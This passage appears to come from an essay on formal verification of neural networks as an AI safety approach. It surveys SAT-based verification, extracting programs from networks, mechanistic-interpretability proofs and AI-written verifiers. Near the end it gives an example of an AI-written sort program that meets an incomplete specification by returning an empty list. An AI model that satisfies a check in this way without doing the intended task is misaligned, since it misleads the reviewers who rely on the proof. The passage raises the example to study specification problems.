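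Tracking a separate range for each neuron cannot refute a property, and it can fail to prove a true one, because separate ranges discard the links between neurons. Narodytska and colleagues' layer-by-layer SAT search avoids that loss by passing exact bit patterns between the parts of a binarized network, but it may need an exponential number of rounds. A combined method might use ranges first and bit patterns only where the ranges fail. Nobody seems to have tried this on a large binarized network.

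A ternary language model with 2 billion parameters is almost 3,000 times larger than the biggest network in the table. If each layer passes on 2,500 numbers for each of 100 tokens, splitting the model between two layers requires ranges for 250,000 values, and every further split can widen the ranges. Duong and colleagues observe that networks are growing faster than the memory of graphics processors. Splitting eases that problem, but each piece would also need a meaningful specification, and nobody knows what a middle layer must guarantee for the final answer to be honest.

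### Programs extracted from networks

Tegmark and Omohundro propose replacing the network with ordinary code. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and that once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently. An AI could write out the algorithm directly, or a second AI could recover it from the trained network's weights through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

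In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which an automated method turned a network trained to add numbers into a Python program. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

A proof of that kind can cover inputs of any length because a program has loops. Suppose the program adds decimal numbers digit by digit. After i digits, this statement should hold:

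result so far + carry × 10ⁱ = sum of the last i digits of both numbers

When a program adds two numbers digit by digit, the digits written so far, plus the carry times its place value, equal the sum of the parts already processed. For 47 + 85, the program writes 2 and carries 1 after the first digit, and 2 + 1 × 10 = 7 + 5. After the second digit, it has written 32 and carries 1, and 32 + 1 × 100 = 47 + 85. If this relation holds before a step, it also holds after it, so a short proof covers any number of steps. A SAT formula for a network covers only inputs of one fixed size, and binarizing the network would not add the loop that this kind of proof relies on.

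Published results are still small in scale. In the 2024 paper *Opening the AI Black Box*, Eric Michaud and colleagues tested such a method on 62 simple algorithmic tasks. It found working programs for 32 of them, including 13 that GPT-4 failed to solve by writing code directly. These tasks have short, known algorithms, but it is much less clear that a language model's knowledge has a compact form. A program for recognizing cats might be a table of millions of numbers with no loop to reason about, and verifying it would be much the same problem as verifying the original network.

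In the same talk, Tegmark conjectures in reply that the share of a network's knowledge that can be turned into code grows with its intelligence. People can express some of what they know as programs, while cats can't, and a more intelligent system might be able to express more. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need roughly human-level general intelligence before it can explain its own knowledge as code, and by then the safety method could come too late. Studying the network from outside might avoid this delay if interpretability tools improve quickly enough.

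Even a perfectly extracted program can't be verified without a specification. An addition program is easy to specify, because its result must equal the sum of its inputs. If the program advises patients or negotiates contracts, people could read the extracted code but would still have to work out what to prove about it.

### Shorter proofs from a network's mechanism

Understanding how a network works can also shorten a proof about it. Suppose a small transformer reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. Running it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, would prove its exact accuracy. If researchers find that it gives most of its attention to the largest number and then copies that number to the output, they can use thousands of checks instead of millions to prove a limit on its error. They check how attention compares the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of numbers and whether each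 number is copied correctly, then calculate how large the combined error could be.

Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They proved lower limits on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list, and compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of it gave tighter limits. Researchers can therefore use the length of a proof and the tightness of its limit to test whether they have understood a network.

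The main obstacle was noise in the weights. A trained network deviates from the simple mechanism in many small ways, with no pattern that a short proof can use. The proof therefore has to allow for the worst case of each deviation, and these worst cases add up even if the deviations mostly cancel in practice. In a large model, the total could easily be too large for the proof to guarantee anything useful.

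Later the same year, Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of shuffling a set of objects. Their method took about a thirtieth of the time needed to check every input, and it proved that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate. These tasks, too, have exact answers and few enough inputs to check them all.

Both projects worked with full-precision networks. Discrete weights might remove some of the noise, or they might replace a smooth mechanism with many exceptions, and no experiment has tested which happens. The proofs establish average accuracy over all inputs, which suits a task with a known answer but would not rule out one rare and disastrous output.

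### Verifiers and proofs written by AI

Dickson doubts that advances in AI will help formal verification enough before it is too late. AI has already started to help with verification software. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak wrote Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, mostly with the model Claude Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α-β-CROWN, which builds on years of research. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, including zonotopes, integer programming and adjustable linear bounds. Its developers describe only its branch-and-bound solver as possibly new.

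An AI-written verifier needs certificates as much as any other, even though the organizers found no wrong answers from Vibecheck. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. A checker can be very small, and one for the formal mathematics system Metamath has about 300 lines of Python. Certificates for network verifiers are still limited. Elboher and colleagues point out that current proof-producing verifiers don't support the simplified networks that other tools use to verify larger ones.

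AI can write verified software in addition to verifiers. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs. The software includes encryption and the TLS 1.3 protocol, which protects web traffic. A prover checked each attempt and the agents repaired any code it rejected, so their mistakes did not count as verified code. Larger programs are harder because the statements about separate functions must fit together. *Local Success Does Not Compose* tested language models on programs with two to five connected functions and found that they struggled, although newer models may do better.

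Of the four premises, decision stands to gain the most from AI's help. AI can write faster solvers, look for intermediate conditions at which to split a proof, and suggest how a network works. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that AI can also overturn expectations about algorithms, though the result has no practical use at realistic sizes. But AI can't shorten the shortest proof of a true property. If even that proof is enormous for a given network, developers would have to choose a different network.

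AI researchers could also help with construction by searching for discrete architectures that are both capable and easy to verify, or by turning parts of a network into code. For transfer, AI can prove that the deployed software matches the formula and can draft a model of the surroundings. It still needs measurements to show that that model is right, and some of those are slow or impossible to collect.

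AI helps least directly with the premise about specification. An AI can translate a request into a formula and point out missing cases, but somebody must decide whether the formula matches what people want. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave that step to humans, with AI assistance. Suppose an AI writes a program to sort a list, along with the specification "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and a prover would accept it. A person can spot the missing condition, that the output must contain the same items as the input, because everyone agrees on what sorting means. People don't agree on what a complete specification of honesty would contain, so a reviewer could not tell whether an AI's draft had left out something equally important.
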